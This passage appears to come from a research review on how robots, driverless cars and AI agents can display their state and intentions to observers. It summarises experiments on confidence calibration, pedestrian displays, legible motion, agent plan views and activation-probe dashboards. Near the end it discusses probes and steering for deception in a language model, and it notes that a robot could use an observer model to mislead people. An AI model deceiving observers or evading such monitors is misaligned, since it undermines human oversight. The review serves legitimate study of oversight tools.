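In a related icing experiment, reported in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Accurate information from either display improved how pilots handled the ice. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays, which show only an instruction and so give pilots less to check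 it against.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

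| | 60% displayed | 70% displayed | 80% displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people adopted the advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| People who noticed the wrong confidence | 29% | – | 26% |

When the displayed confidence was 10 points too high or too low, people lost around 40% of the benefit of the advice. Most of them thought the confidence was about right. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

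People can learn to correct for a misleading display if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour among a set of dots. The colours were equally common, so the displayed confidence was the only useful clue. After each judgement, participants learned whether they had been correct.

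| Relation between confidence and accuracy | Correct in first 10 trials | Correct in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model the learning with a formula:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the displayed confidence, v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, b is baseline trust, and w is the weight the person gives to the display. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the display at face value. On average, participants began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69, so they treated a displayed 50% as 65% and a displayed 10% as about 29%. After each trial, b and w shift in proportion to how surprising the outcome was.

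A person mainly has to lower b to cope with an overconfident AI, but coping with one whose confidence is reversed requires making w negative, which means abandoning the assumption that more confidence is better. In the reversed condition, 44% of participants never adapted, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

These results are encouraging for a display that people use many times a day. They are less encouraging for an emergency brake, because a driver may see it act once in several years and won't get 50 rounds of feedback. The AI's confidence was also an unusually good clue in this experiment, where someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

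Nizri and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and others in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI exaggerated its confidence. This could happen if people had been rejecting too much good advice. But exaggeration would ruin a display meant to help observers anticipate the system's actions, unless the displayed threshold were adjusted to match.

Nizri and colleagues found in their experiments that calibration alone made almost no difference. They showed 150 people forecasts of rain and 175 people predictions of whether borrowers would repay loans. Correcting the rain program cut its calibration error from about 9 points to less than 1, but people's decisions followed the corrected numbers about as closely as the uncorrected ones, and trust did not change.

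Nizri and colleagues measured something different from Li and colleagues, so the two results may not conflict, though they seem to. Nizri and colleagues used the correlation between the displayed numbers and people's ratings, which can stay the same if every number is 10 points too high and every rating rises to match. This correlation could easily miss the harm that Li and colleagues found.

Decisions followed the display more closely when Nizri and colleagues stretched the calibrated numbers towards 0 and 100%. The stretching was meant to offset people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and low ones as higher. By the formula used in the study, people treat a displayed 90% about as they should treat 79%. The stretched display is deliberately miscalibrated, though, and agreeing with the program more closely improves decisions only when the program is right.

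An overconfident display may also affect how people judge themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's displayed confidence. This worsened self-assessment among people who were overconfident, but less so than the AI. The effect is serious for supervisors, whose own judgement is supposed to be the independent check.

### Does a smooth display mislead more than a label?

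People might forgive a wrong label, such as "likely", more readily than a bar that wrongly shows 83%, because only the bar looks like a measurement. If so, a continuous display would be more dangerous than a discrete one whenever the underlying number is unreliable.

*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) reports the closest test. One hundred young adults chose prescription drug plans with help from a program that displayed its confidence as 25%, 50% or 75%. Four groups each saw the confidence in a different format: a number, a pie chart with a number, a labelled category with a number, or a cartoon face. A fifth group saw no confidence display. The program was right as often as the display indicated in half the trials, and 67% of the time regardless of the display in the other half.

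The type of display made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the program or how readily they followed it. This is only weak evidence against the idea that precise-looking displays are more persuasive, because none of the displays moved and the "label" included a number. Participants could also check the plans themselves and got feedback after every choice.

The participants may hardly have used the display. Price scored behaviour from 1 (rejecting the advice at once) to 4 (accepting it at once). When confidence matched accuracy, the average score rose from 2.1 at 25% confidence to 3.2 at 75% for people with a display, and from 2.2 to 2.9 for people without one, so most of the change must have come from judging the advice itself. Earlier research reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) also suggests that feedback about an AI's performance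 can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate.

A simple calculation suggests that a continuous bar and a discrete light mislead observers in different ways. Suppose the system's belief is always 0.10 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The bar is then always wrong by 0.10, which may not matter. A three-step light that changes at 0.33 and 0.67 is wrong only when the correct value lies within 0.10 below one of those thresholds, which is about a fifth of the scale. When the light is wrong, however, it shows the wrong category, such as "danger" instead of "caution".

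Movement adds a risk that Price's displays could not reveal. People can use a bar's movement to predict when the system will act, so a bar moving at the wrong speed leads them to expect the action at a specific but wrong time. A label that doesn't suggest a time can't mislead them in this way. The worry about smooth displays is therefore reasonable, but nobody has shown that they mislead people more than labels do when both use the same faulty number.

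### Adding an indicator of trustworthiness

One way to handle a mismatch is to show how reliable the main reading is. Designers could blur the end of the bar when the system has little evidence, or show a second number such as Bel(X), the system's belief that the answer is among the options it is considering.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave 126 new participants the same task, but told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on their practice answers. Recognition of overconfidence rose from 26% to 74%, and recognition of underconfidence from 29% to 76%. But participants also trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected more good advice. Their final results were not significantly better.

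When participants learned that the underconfident AI was more accurate than its displayed confidence, they had reason to rely on it more, but they trusted it less. They seem to have taken any fault in the display as a sign of a bad system. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes a similar result for hedged wording, which made people accept fewer answers without helping them tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

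A general warning like this doesn't show which answers to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots benefited from confidence information that changed from case to case. So a second indicator is more promising if it varies with the situation, for instance by dropping when a camera is dirty. If designers know that a system is 10 points overconfident, correcting the number is better than printing a warning beside it.

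A second indicator can be wrong too. If the same software computes both readings from the same camera, one fault can make both wrong. A second indicator is most useful when it has its own source of information. At Three Mile Island, the sound of escaping steam would have been such an indicator.

### Failures that the system has not detected

A display of a system's belief can't warn of a particular failure that has left no trace in the system's data. Suppose a car's camera produces the same image whether the road ahead is empty or has an unlit cyclist on it. The computer calculates the same belief from that image in both cases, so the bar shows the same reading. Making the bar smoother, faster or more accurate wouldn't help, because the computer can't tell the two situations apart. This is why the confidence bar in the Iowa simulator stayed full during the unannounced failures.

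Good calibration helps only on average. If the bar shows a 2% chance of a collision at 1,000 different moments, and the car is well calibrated, about 20 of those moments are dangerous. The 2% allows for cyclists that the camera misses, but the driver can't tell from it which moments are the dangerous ones.

Improving on this requires information that the system's belief lacks. A second sensor of a different type might detect the cyclist. The system can also check whether its actions are having the expected effect. Beggs and Tucker point out that even an ordinary heating controller can light a fault lamp when its actions don't seem to work. This check would reveal failed brakes, but it would not reveal a missed cyclist if the car never tried to brake.

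The other source is a person looking at the road, but people cross-check automation less often as it becomes more reliable. Schuler (2024) found this in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* by combining the results of earlier experiments on alarms. When the automation was silent, as an automatic brake is when it misses a cyclist, cross-checking appeared to fall even faster than when it sounded an alarm, although the difference was only marginally significant.

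## How do bystanders read the intentions of robots and driverless vehicles?

A pedestrian can't see the dashboard of an approaching car, and a visitor in an office corridor has had no training on the robot coming the other way. Displays for bystanders therefore have to be readable from a distance and make sense to people who have never seen them. Designers have tried coloured lights, icons and moving bands of light. Some have instead changed how the machine moves, so that its path or braking shows what it will do.

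### Coloured lights on a service robot

CoBot is a wheeled robot that carries objects and escorts visitors around a building at Carnegie Mellon University. It can't press lift buttons or load its own basket, so it needs help from passers-by. In *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights*, Baraka and Veloso (2020) gave it light strips because people walking past often can't hear its speech or read its screen.

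The robot's software tracks 17 variables, including its speed, its planned route and its battery level. Baraka and Veloso combine these into yes-or-no statements. "Escorting", for example, is true when the current service is an escort and the current task is to navigate. They attach a number to some statements, such as the percentage of the route covered, and then group statements that a passer-by can treat alike.

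| Group | Examples | Light pattern | Number that can adjust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a known goal | Escorting a visitor, charging | Green bar that rises from the bottom | Share of the route covered, battery level |
| Interrupted | Blocked by a person, stopped by a fault | Red light that comes on fast and fades slowly | Time spent blocked, seriousness of the fault |
| Waiting for a person | Needing someone to press a lift button | Soft blue light that flashes slowly | None |

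The lights combine a mode label with a continuous display. The statement selects the pattern, and the number adjusts it. For example, if the green bar used all 91 lights on the robot's body, 68 would be on after 45 metres of a 60-metre route.

Several statements can be true at once, so the software must rank them. "Blocked" comes before "asking for help at a lift", which comes before "escorting". If someone steps in front of the robot three-quarters of the way through an escort, the red light replaces the green bar, and the visitor can't see the progress until the path is clear. That seems reasonable, since the escort can't continue anyway.

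A second strip, around the base, shows which way the robot is about to turn and uses colour to show speed. Red means fast on this strip but blocked on the body, which could confuse people. Baraka and Veloso had already seen this problem with the progress bar. Red and green was the most popular combination for the bar among the 38 robotics, design and engineering specialists they consulted, but once the robot was in use, the red confused people who associated it with "blocked". They changed the bar's background to a faint blue.

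To test the patterns, Baraka and Veloso showed 42 people nine videos of the robot and asked them to choose among four explanations of what it was doing. People who saw the lights chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw the same scenes with the lights off. The lights did not make them significantly more confident in their answers. Most passers-by have no list of answers to choose from. Grella cites research on the light rings of smart speakers in which users identified only about a third of the patterns tested.

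The videos tested comprehension, not anticipation. Participants had to say why the robot had stopped, for example, rather than what it would do next.

In a field trial, the robot waited by a lift with a message on its screen asking people to press the button. With the blue light flashing, 17 of 30 passers-by helped, compared with 7 of 30 with the lights off. The difference is statistically significant, but much of it came from one floor, where 7 of 10 people helped with the lights on and 1 of 10 with them off. On the other two floors combined, 10 of 20 helped with the lights on and 6 of 20 with them off. Any flashing light might have worked as well by drawing attention to the screen. Testing that would have required a second pattern with no particular meaning.

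### Displays on the outside of cars

A human driver can wave a pedestrian across, but a driverless car needs another way to do this. Researchers have proposed many external displays, called external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs).

The simplest displays have a fixed message. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), a flashing pedestrian icon meant that the car was giving way, and a flashing vehicle icon meant that it was not. Other displays signal only one of these intentions. Participants in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* learned that a lit display meant the car was giving way, but that a car with an unlit display might or might not stop. When the display is unlit, pedestrians have to watch the car itself.

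External displays seem to make pedestrians' decisions easier. In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), participants reported hesitating in 42.5% of encounters with an automated car that had no display, 18.1% with an automated car that had one, and 14.4% with an ordinary car whose driver gestured to them. Explaining the display made little further difference, raising the share of encounters in which participants reported no hesitation only from 65% to 68%.

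Displays may also make people less cautious. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 153 people said how they would cross in front of a fully self-driving car. With a display, the share who would wait for the car to stop completely fell from 41% to 30%. People who cross sooner save time, but they would have less protection if the display were wrong.

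### Does it help to show how close the car is to stopping?

A display can also change as the car approaches. Dey, Holländer and colleagues (2020), in *Distance-Dependent eHMIs for the Interaction Between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians*, compared such displays with a simpler signal. Their 24 participants watched videos of a car approaching at 50 kilometres per hour and continuously moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross in front of it. A draft of the paper, *Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians*, describes the three displays:

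- **Pulsing bar:** a turquoise light bar on the bumper glowed steadily while the car drove itself and pulsed when it was going to stop.
- **Pedestrian tracker:** in addition to the pulsing bar, a light on the windscreen moved to stay in line with the pedestrian.
- **Progress bar:** in addition to the pulsing bar, a band of light spread across the windscreen and filled it when the car came to rest.

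The light bar on the bumper began to pulse when the car was 60 metres away, and the car began to brake at 45 metres, so the light gave about a second's notice of the braking.

The tracker made people willing to cross soonest. The progress bar, the display most like a moving point, was not significantly better than the pulsing bar alone until the last second before the car stopped, when pedestrians could already see that it had almost stopped. The progress bar probably added little because people can watch a braking car slow down and get closer. The tracker showed whether the car had detected a particular pedestrian, which people can't tell from the car's movement.

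Even so, 13 participants preferred the progress bar and 12 preferred the tracker. One participant who preferred the tracker could not judge from the progress bar how long the car would take to stop.

The displays' advantage over no display is less certain. Every participant saw the videos without a display first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The experimenter also explained each display beforehand, which won't happen on a street. Dey and colleagues claimed in the draft's abstract that the extra information led to quicker decisions, but in the published abstract they mention only better comprehension and greater willingness to cross.

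A display is most useful when the car's movement is misleading. In some videos, the car slowed to 20 kilometres per hour and then drove on without stopping. With no display, people became more willing to cross as it slowed, then abruptly changed their minds. A two-state signal was enough to correct this mistake, as people remained less willing to cross when the turquoise bar glowed steadily.

Countdowns could also show when a waiting car will set off again. Colley et al. (2022) warn that the effects of such timers are unclear and that time pressure could tempt people to run in front of the car. The progress bar would have shrunk as a countdown before the car moved off, but the experiment did not test this because the videos ended three seconds after the car stopped.

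### Turquoise marker lamps

Some external lights show other road users only that a car is driving itself. *Study in the Hi-Drive project* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), treats automation status and the intention to stop as separate things a light might signal. Lamps for automation status are usually turquoise, a colour that traffic lights and ordinary vehicle lamps don't use.

The law on turquoise lamps has varied from place to place. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that two US states had allowed it to use them. California's permission covered test vehicles for an initial two years, and Nevada's covered production cars from the 2026 model year. An automated car may not have a turquoise lamp, so pedestrians can't assume that a person is driving a car without one.

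A marker lamp is a mode label, with the same strengths and weaknesses as the labels in cockpits. A pedestrian who sees it can infer that a nod from the person behind the wheel may mean nothing, and a police officer can understand why that person is reading. But the lamp doesn't indicate whether the car is about to stop, because it looks the same either way.

A marker lamp could also conflict with other displays. On the car that Dey and colleagues tested, a steady turquoise light meant both that the car was driving itself and that it was not going to stop. A marker lamp stays on while the car stops, so pedestrians who had learned that a steady turquoise light means the car won't stop might hesitate when a car with a marker lamp gives way to them. That mistake is fairly safe. It would be more dangerous if one manufacturer used a pulsing turquoise light for "giving way" and another used it for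 a fault, because a pedestrian could then step in front of a car that was not going to stop.

### What pedestrians learn from the car's movement

Pedestrians decide when to cross mainly from a car's speed, distance and rolling motion, according to the research reviewed in *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026). External displays shorten a crossing by about a second, which the paper says may be too little to justify their cost. The paper also evaluates the car's movement as if it were a display, including the slight backwards rock when the car stops.

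Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested whether people can tell why a car is slowing down. Participants in virtual-reality headsets stood beside a road, with traffic queued at a red light to their left. A car approached from the right at 30 miles per hour and began to brake 40 metres away. In 24 of every 30 trials, it stopped for the pedestrian. In the other six, it braked more gently and drove past to join the queue.

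The two kinds of braking are hard to tell apart at first. At the braking rates in the experiment (2.43 and 1.52 metres per second squared), the two cars would be only half a metre apart after one second and 1.8 metres apart after two.

The experiment also compared two lights that came on when the car braked for any reason. One was a slowly pulsing band around the windscreen, and the other was flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to signal that they are giving way. The table shows how often people crossed while the car was between 6 and 39 metres away, when its intention was most ambiguous.

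| Reason for braking | No display | Pulsing band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to the pedestrian | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Joining the queue | 11% | 7% | 17% |

Even with no display, people crossed about twice as often or more when the car was giving way as when it was not. They must have relied on the car's movement, because nothing else distinguished the two cases. The headlights made people more likely to cross in both cases but did not clearly help them tell whether the car was giving way. The headlights also led to more collisions than the pulsing band.

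The pulsing band made no significant difference to these crossings. Nobody had told participants what the band meant. They already had an idea of what flashing headlights meant, which made the headlights more influential but not more reliable as a signal.

The lights in this experiment accurately showed that the car was braking, but they misled people who thought it was braking for them. Lee and colleagues also cite a study with a false signal, in which participants had learned to rely on a display. When the display indicated that the car was giving way and it did not, about 30% of them collided with it. In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, people became more cautious over repeated trials, but on a real road a pedestrian's first mistake could be fatal.

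A car could make its intention clearer by braking harder at the start. Braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, it would be a metre behind the queue-joining car after one second, twice the earlier gap. But if it kept braking at that rate, it would stop about 14 metres from the pedestrian instead of 3, which would waste time and jolt its passengers.

### Paths that reveal the goal

Robotics researchers call movement *legible* when an observer can quickly infer its goal, so the movement itself serves as a continuous display. *Legibility and predictability of robot motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines legibility mathematically and distinguishes it from *predictability*, which is how well a movement matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The most predictable path is usually the most direct one, but the start of a direct path may fit several goals equally well.

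Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. After watching part of a path, an observer assigns each possible goal G a probability:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C − V(now, G)) / exp(−V(start, G))

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, C is the cost of the path so far, and V is the lowest cost of getting from a given place to the goal. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The formula makes a goal less likely the more of a detour the path would be for someone heading there.

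A path's legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the robot's real goal G* along the way:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

Here T is the duration of the whole movement. The weight f(t) shrinks steadily to zero, so a correct inference near the start counts for much more than one near the end.

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a hall and is going to the right-hand of two doors. Both doors are 10 metres ahead, one 2 metres to the left and the other 2 metres to the right. The robot could go straight to its door, or it could move diagonally until it is directly in line with the door and then go forward. Assume that the cost function is the distance travelled in metres and that both doors seem equally likely to an observer at the start.

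| Distance travelled | Probability of the right-hand door, direct path | Probability of the right-hand door, legible path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 55% | 65% |
| 5 m | 67% | 78% |
| 8 m | 88% | 89% |

If the robot moves at one metre per second, an observer who waits until they are 75% sure could name the door it is heading for after 6.3 seconds on the direct path and 4.1 seconds on the legible one. The legible path takes 0.6 seconds (6%) longer, but the observer can name the door 2.2 seconds earlier.

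Legible movement has an advantage over lights, because the path always matches the robot's movement, whereas a faulty lamp may not. The path is still only evidence of the robot's goal, since the robot may change its plan. The calculation also includes only the goals the designer listed. If the designer had forgotten a storeroom on the right, the swing to the right might lead people to expect the robot to go there.

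There is some evidence that legible movement helps people. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a 2015 experiment by Dragan and colleagues in which participants had to act on their prediction of a robot arm's goal. Legible movements made the work more fluent and gave participants a greater sense of collaboration.

### Plans that reveal the goal

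Persiani and Hellström extend the idea from paths to sequences of separate actions. They compare the cheapest plan for a goal with the cheapest plan that also includes the actions seen so far:

R = cost of the cheapest plan / cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions

Suppose a kitchen robot takes out a pan. The shortest plan for soup has 10 steps and includes the pan, so R is 1. The shortest plan for a salad has 8 steps, or 10 if the robot has to take out the pan and put it back, so R is 8/10, or 0.8. If all goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the model makes each goal's probability proportional to exp(R / τ), where τ controls how strongly the simulated observer reacts to inefficiency. The probability of soup is 88% with τ at 0.1, but only 55% with τ at 1. A designer who chose the wrong τ would misjudge how clear the robot's actions were to real people.

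The robot also has to allow for what the observer knows. In Persiani and Hellström's example, a rescue robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map that doesn't show the obstacles inside. The commander might think the robot's easiest route leads to another room. The robot therefore evaluates its plans using the commander's map and chooses a harder route over some obstacles, because that route shows the commander more clearly which room it is heading for.

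Persiani and Hellström's program generates up to 200 plans for the real goal and scores each one for legibility, minus a penalty for length. They tested it on nine standard sets of planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering parcels. The averages below compare the plan the program chose with the shortest one.

| Penalty for length | Legibility score | Plan length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 times as high | 2.09 times as long |
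| 0.01 per step | 1.16 times as high | 1.36 times as long |
| 0.1 per step | 1.01 times as high | the same |

The averages combine very different results. When the simulated observer saw every action and there was no penalty, plans for getting around a campus became 32% more legible with 10% more steps. Plans for stacking blocks became more than twice as legible but six times as long, because the robot could keep repeating actions that pointed to its goal. No human observers took part, so the scores measure only how legible the plans were to the simulated observer.

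The rescue robot could display the room's name as text on the commander's screen without traveling any farther. Legible plans make more sense when the observer has no screen, or when they serve as a continuing check on a goal the robot has already announced.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a robot can also use a model of its observer to mislead them. If the robot in the hall had first veered left instead of right, by the same amount, the simulated observer would have been 65% sure of the wrong door after two metres.

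## Can the state of an AI agent be displayed in these ways?

People can learn something about a robot's or a car's plan by watching it move, but an AI agent that works inside a computer gives them much less to watch. Most current agents use a *language model*, a neural network that produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A surrounding program gives the model a task, carries out the action the model writes, such as opening a web page, and adds the result to the text. The model then writes its next action.

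An emergency brake has one estimate and one threshold, so its designers know what to put on the bar. A language-model agent often has neither. It may be about to delete a folder although no variable in its software represents that intention. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token, but this covers only the next fragment of text. The program usually picks among the likely tokens at random, so two runs from the same point can lead to different actions. The plan may also change halfway through. An agent booking a train ticket might meet an error on one website, switch to another and end up comparing coaches.

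The program around the model can still have fixed rules. If it always stops for permission before a payment, the label "waiting for approval" is easy to make reliable. For everything else, designers have to infer the agent's state from sources such as its stored plans, its record of past actions, the numbers inside the network or the model's own account of its work.

### Agents with explicit plans

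An older kind of agent, the *belief-desire-intention* agent, stores its state in a form that people can read: a list of beliefs about the world, a list of goals, and a set of plans it is carrying out, called intentions. In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) noticed that agents written in one programming language of this kind deleted an intention when they could not take it any further, so a human teammate couldn't tell whether the task had succeeded or failed. They added four labels: pending, active, success and failure.

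They also added an estimate of how complete each task is. Before the agent starts, software lists every sequence of steps that a request could lead to. While the agent works, the estimate is

progress = position of the latest step / number of steps in the full sequence

Suppose a task has four steps: receiving the request, choosing a plan and carrying out two actions. The first action is step 3 of 4, so the estimate is 75%. If that action fails and the agent switches to a plan with three actions, it is at step 2 of 5, and the estimate drops to 40%. The drop is correct, because more work remains. Under Grella's rule for the Signal Rail, the bar would have to stay at 75% unless the display marked the new plan as a new phase.

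The estimate counts steps and ignores how long they take. In Archibald and colleagues' example, a drone takes off, flies along a route and retrieves an object. Taking off and flying the whole route are one action each, so the bar could stand still for most of the mission. The drone's beliefs would be more useful for predicting what it will do next. It has one rule to land and park if it believes its engine is faulty, and another to send its coordinates to a human teammate once it has parked. A teammate who knew these rules and saw "engine malfunction" appear among the beliefs could predict both actions.

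Archibald and colleagues used software to check all 44 states of their drone model and confirmed that a completed task always ends up labelled "success" and a blocked one "failure". This is an unusually strong guarantee that the display is reliable, although they did not test it on people. The guarantee is possible because the drone's designers write out every plan in advance and the method excludes plans that can call themselves. A language-model agent can invent new steps as it goes, so its progress cannot be calculated as a fraction of a full sequence.

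### Showing what the agent is doing

The program around a language model can record when a message arrives, when the model starts to generate text and which tool is running. Grella's Signal Rail displays such events on one line of a text window. The left end of the line stands for input, the middle for processing and the right end for output. Each of the twelve states has its own kind of movement, so that people can recognise it without reading the label or seeing the colour. The last column below lists what an observer should be able to predict, though Grella has not yet tested this with users.

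| State | Movement | What an observer could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | A marker crosses the middle of the line again and again | A reply or action will come, but not when |
| Acting, progress known | A bar fills | Roughly when the action will finish |
| Acting, progress unknown | A small block travels along the line | The action will end, but not when |
| Waiting | The pattern freezes and one mark pulses | Nothing will happen until the wait ends |
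| Needs input | Two marks alternate, leading back to the left | Nothing will happen until the user replies |

Most of these movements only show which mode the agent is in. The thinking marker moves steadily, but its position doesn't show how close the agent is to an answer. A user familiar with progress bars might still expect a reply when the marker nears the end of its path.

Grella built the display into a working voice assistant and connected it to real signals. The listening pattern grows with the volume at the microphone. The bar fills only while the assistant runs a timer, because that tool has a real countdown. Grella left out the warning state because the assistant had no real condition to trigger it. The display is therefore reliable, but it seldom shows users anything they can extrapolate.

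People may also find twelve patterns hard to tell apart. Grella cites an experiment in which designers tried to convey eleven device states with a single small light, but people could distinguish only five categories. The Signal Rail adds position, shape and a written label to overcome this limit.

### Showing what the agent plans to do

A list of planned steps shows more about the next action. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary software by reading screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Its planner writes the steps, and its executor carries them out. The user sees which steps are complete, active or pending, and can edit the pending ones. Completed steps stay fixed, so a correction doesn't restart the whole task.

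Plover also makes replanning visible. The user can type a correction or draw on the screenshot, for example by circling the right menu. The planner then shows its revised plan next to the old one, with a summary of the differences, and the executor waits for the user's approval. If the agent keeps repeating the same kinds of action while the screen barely changes, Plover infers that the agent is stuck and proposes a recovery step. It requires both signs because a repeated click may be a sensible retry, and an unchanged screen may only be loading.

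The plan on the screen is the one the executor follows, so the display comes close to meeting Beggs and Tucker's reliability condition. But the executor can carry out a correct step wrongly, for instance by clicking the wrong one of two similar menus. If the user takes over the mouse, Plover doesn't yet add the user's actions to the plan, so the plan may then be out of date. The list also shows the order of the steps but not their timing.

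Venkatesan and colleagues tested whether people could step in to save tasks that were failing. They chose 38 tasks in web browsers and office programs that the model Claude 4.5 Sonnet had failed in an earlier evaluation. Plover completed 12 of them without help. An expert then repeated the other 26 and intervened about twice per task, taking less than 30 seconds each time.

| Result | Without help | With an expert's corrections |
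|---|---|---|
| Complete success | 0 | 17 |
| Partial success | 10 | 6 |
| Failure | 16 | 3 |

The expert was the paper's first author, so the table shows what a very skilled user can achieve, and Venkatesan and colleagues present it as an upper limit. They did not test the same expert correcting an agent whose plan was hidden, so the corrections may have mattered more than the visible plan. Some tasks might also have succeeded on a second attempt without help, as 12 of the 38 recorded failures did.

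Ordinary users would probably find it harder. When six people with experience of such tools tried an early prototype, most struggled to judge whether the agent was making progress, especially when it repeated actions that changed little on the screen. All six found drawing on the screenshot more precise than words for showing the agent where to click. Neither test measured how early people noticed that a step was about to go wrong, and a supervisor needs to notice early to stop it.

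### How a probe can drive a bar

A record of actions can't show what a network has computed but not yet acted on. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that estimates some fact from those numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. (This is a different Chen from the one behind the US Army's transparency model.) Two members of the team, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, had proposed in 2023 that chatbots should have dashboards showing the system's models of the user and of itself.

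The dashboard covered the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For age, the method works like this:

1. Language models write 4,000 conversations with imaginary users, each labelled with the user's age group.
2. The researchers run each conversation through the chatbot, add the words "I think the age of this user is", and record the 5,120 activations at the last token.
3. Software finds 5,120 weights that make the weighted sum of the activations high for one age group, such as older adults, and low for the rest.
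4. A formula turns the sum into a probability.
5. The researchers check the probe on conversations that they held back from training. The best probes for the four attributes were right 94% to 98% of the time.
6. During a real chat, the dashboard repeats the calculation as the conversation goes on and shows the result as a bar from 0 to 100%.

The formula in the fourth step is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), where S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

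Each x is an activation and each w is its weight. Suppose there were only three activations, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, with weights 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. Then S is 0.4 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.3, and the bar shows 79%. If the next message changes the activations to 0.7, −0.2 and 2.5, S rises to 2.0 and the bar to 88%.

The formula is continuous, but the activations themselves can change abruptly when a user mentions a grandchild or a homework assignment.

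The bar also has no natural threshold, because a probe reaching 0.9 does not have to trigger anything in a chatbot. A designer could add one by having the surrounding program pause the agent whenever, for example, a deception probe reached 0.9. The bar would then predict the pause as well as the braking bar predicts braking, but it would still not predict the agent's own next action.

Chen and colleagues tried the dashboard with 19 people, who asked the chatbot for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six exchanges, the dashboard's readings of age, gender and education matched the users' own descriptions 78% of the time. The chatbot suggested dresses to one man, and the dashboard explained this by showing that the chatbot had misclassified him as a woman.

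Participants rated their wish to see the readings 6.1 out of 7 on average, though five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's assumptions about them. Nearly half discovered biased answers by changing the settings. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day one after setting the socioeconomic status to low. The study shows that such a display can help people find and correct a chatbot's assumptions, but it did not measure whether they could predict the next reply.

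### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe may detect information that is present in the network but does not affect the model's next action. A bar showing that probe's output would be like the dashboard bar that showed only distance. Researchers can test for this by adding the probe's direction (its list of weights) to the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

Chen and colleagues changed a chatbot's activations and tested the effect on 30 questions per user attribute. When they shifted the activations towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot, which had previously offered direct flights to Hawaii, claimed that there were none. Changing the activations with the probes they had trained to read the attributes had the intended effect on 80% to 93% of the questions, depending on the attribute, so the chatbot evidently did use information about its users. Probes trained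 at a different point, the end of the user's message, succeeded on 93% to 100% but read the attributes slightly less accurately, which makes them less suited to a display.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a much wider gap for deception. They asked a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, whether an honest conversation was deceptive, while adding different directions to its activations. At the strongest setting, the type of probe that best detected deception in unfamiliar text shifted the model's answer by only 13% of the normal difference between honest and deceptive conversations. A simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of conversation, shifted it by 153%. But in unfamiliar scenarios, the simpler direction hardly changed how deceptive the model's own replies were.

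Given these failures, a designer can't assume that a probe's reading influences what an agent does next, although the model may still use the information in another form or another layer.

Probes can also fail on text unlike their training examples. Bajwa and Poesio scored each probe by how often it gave a higher reading to a random example of the behaviour than to a random example without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

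| Behaviour | Best score on text like the training examples | Best score on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.00 | 0.99 in one test, 0.71 in another |
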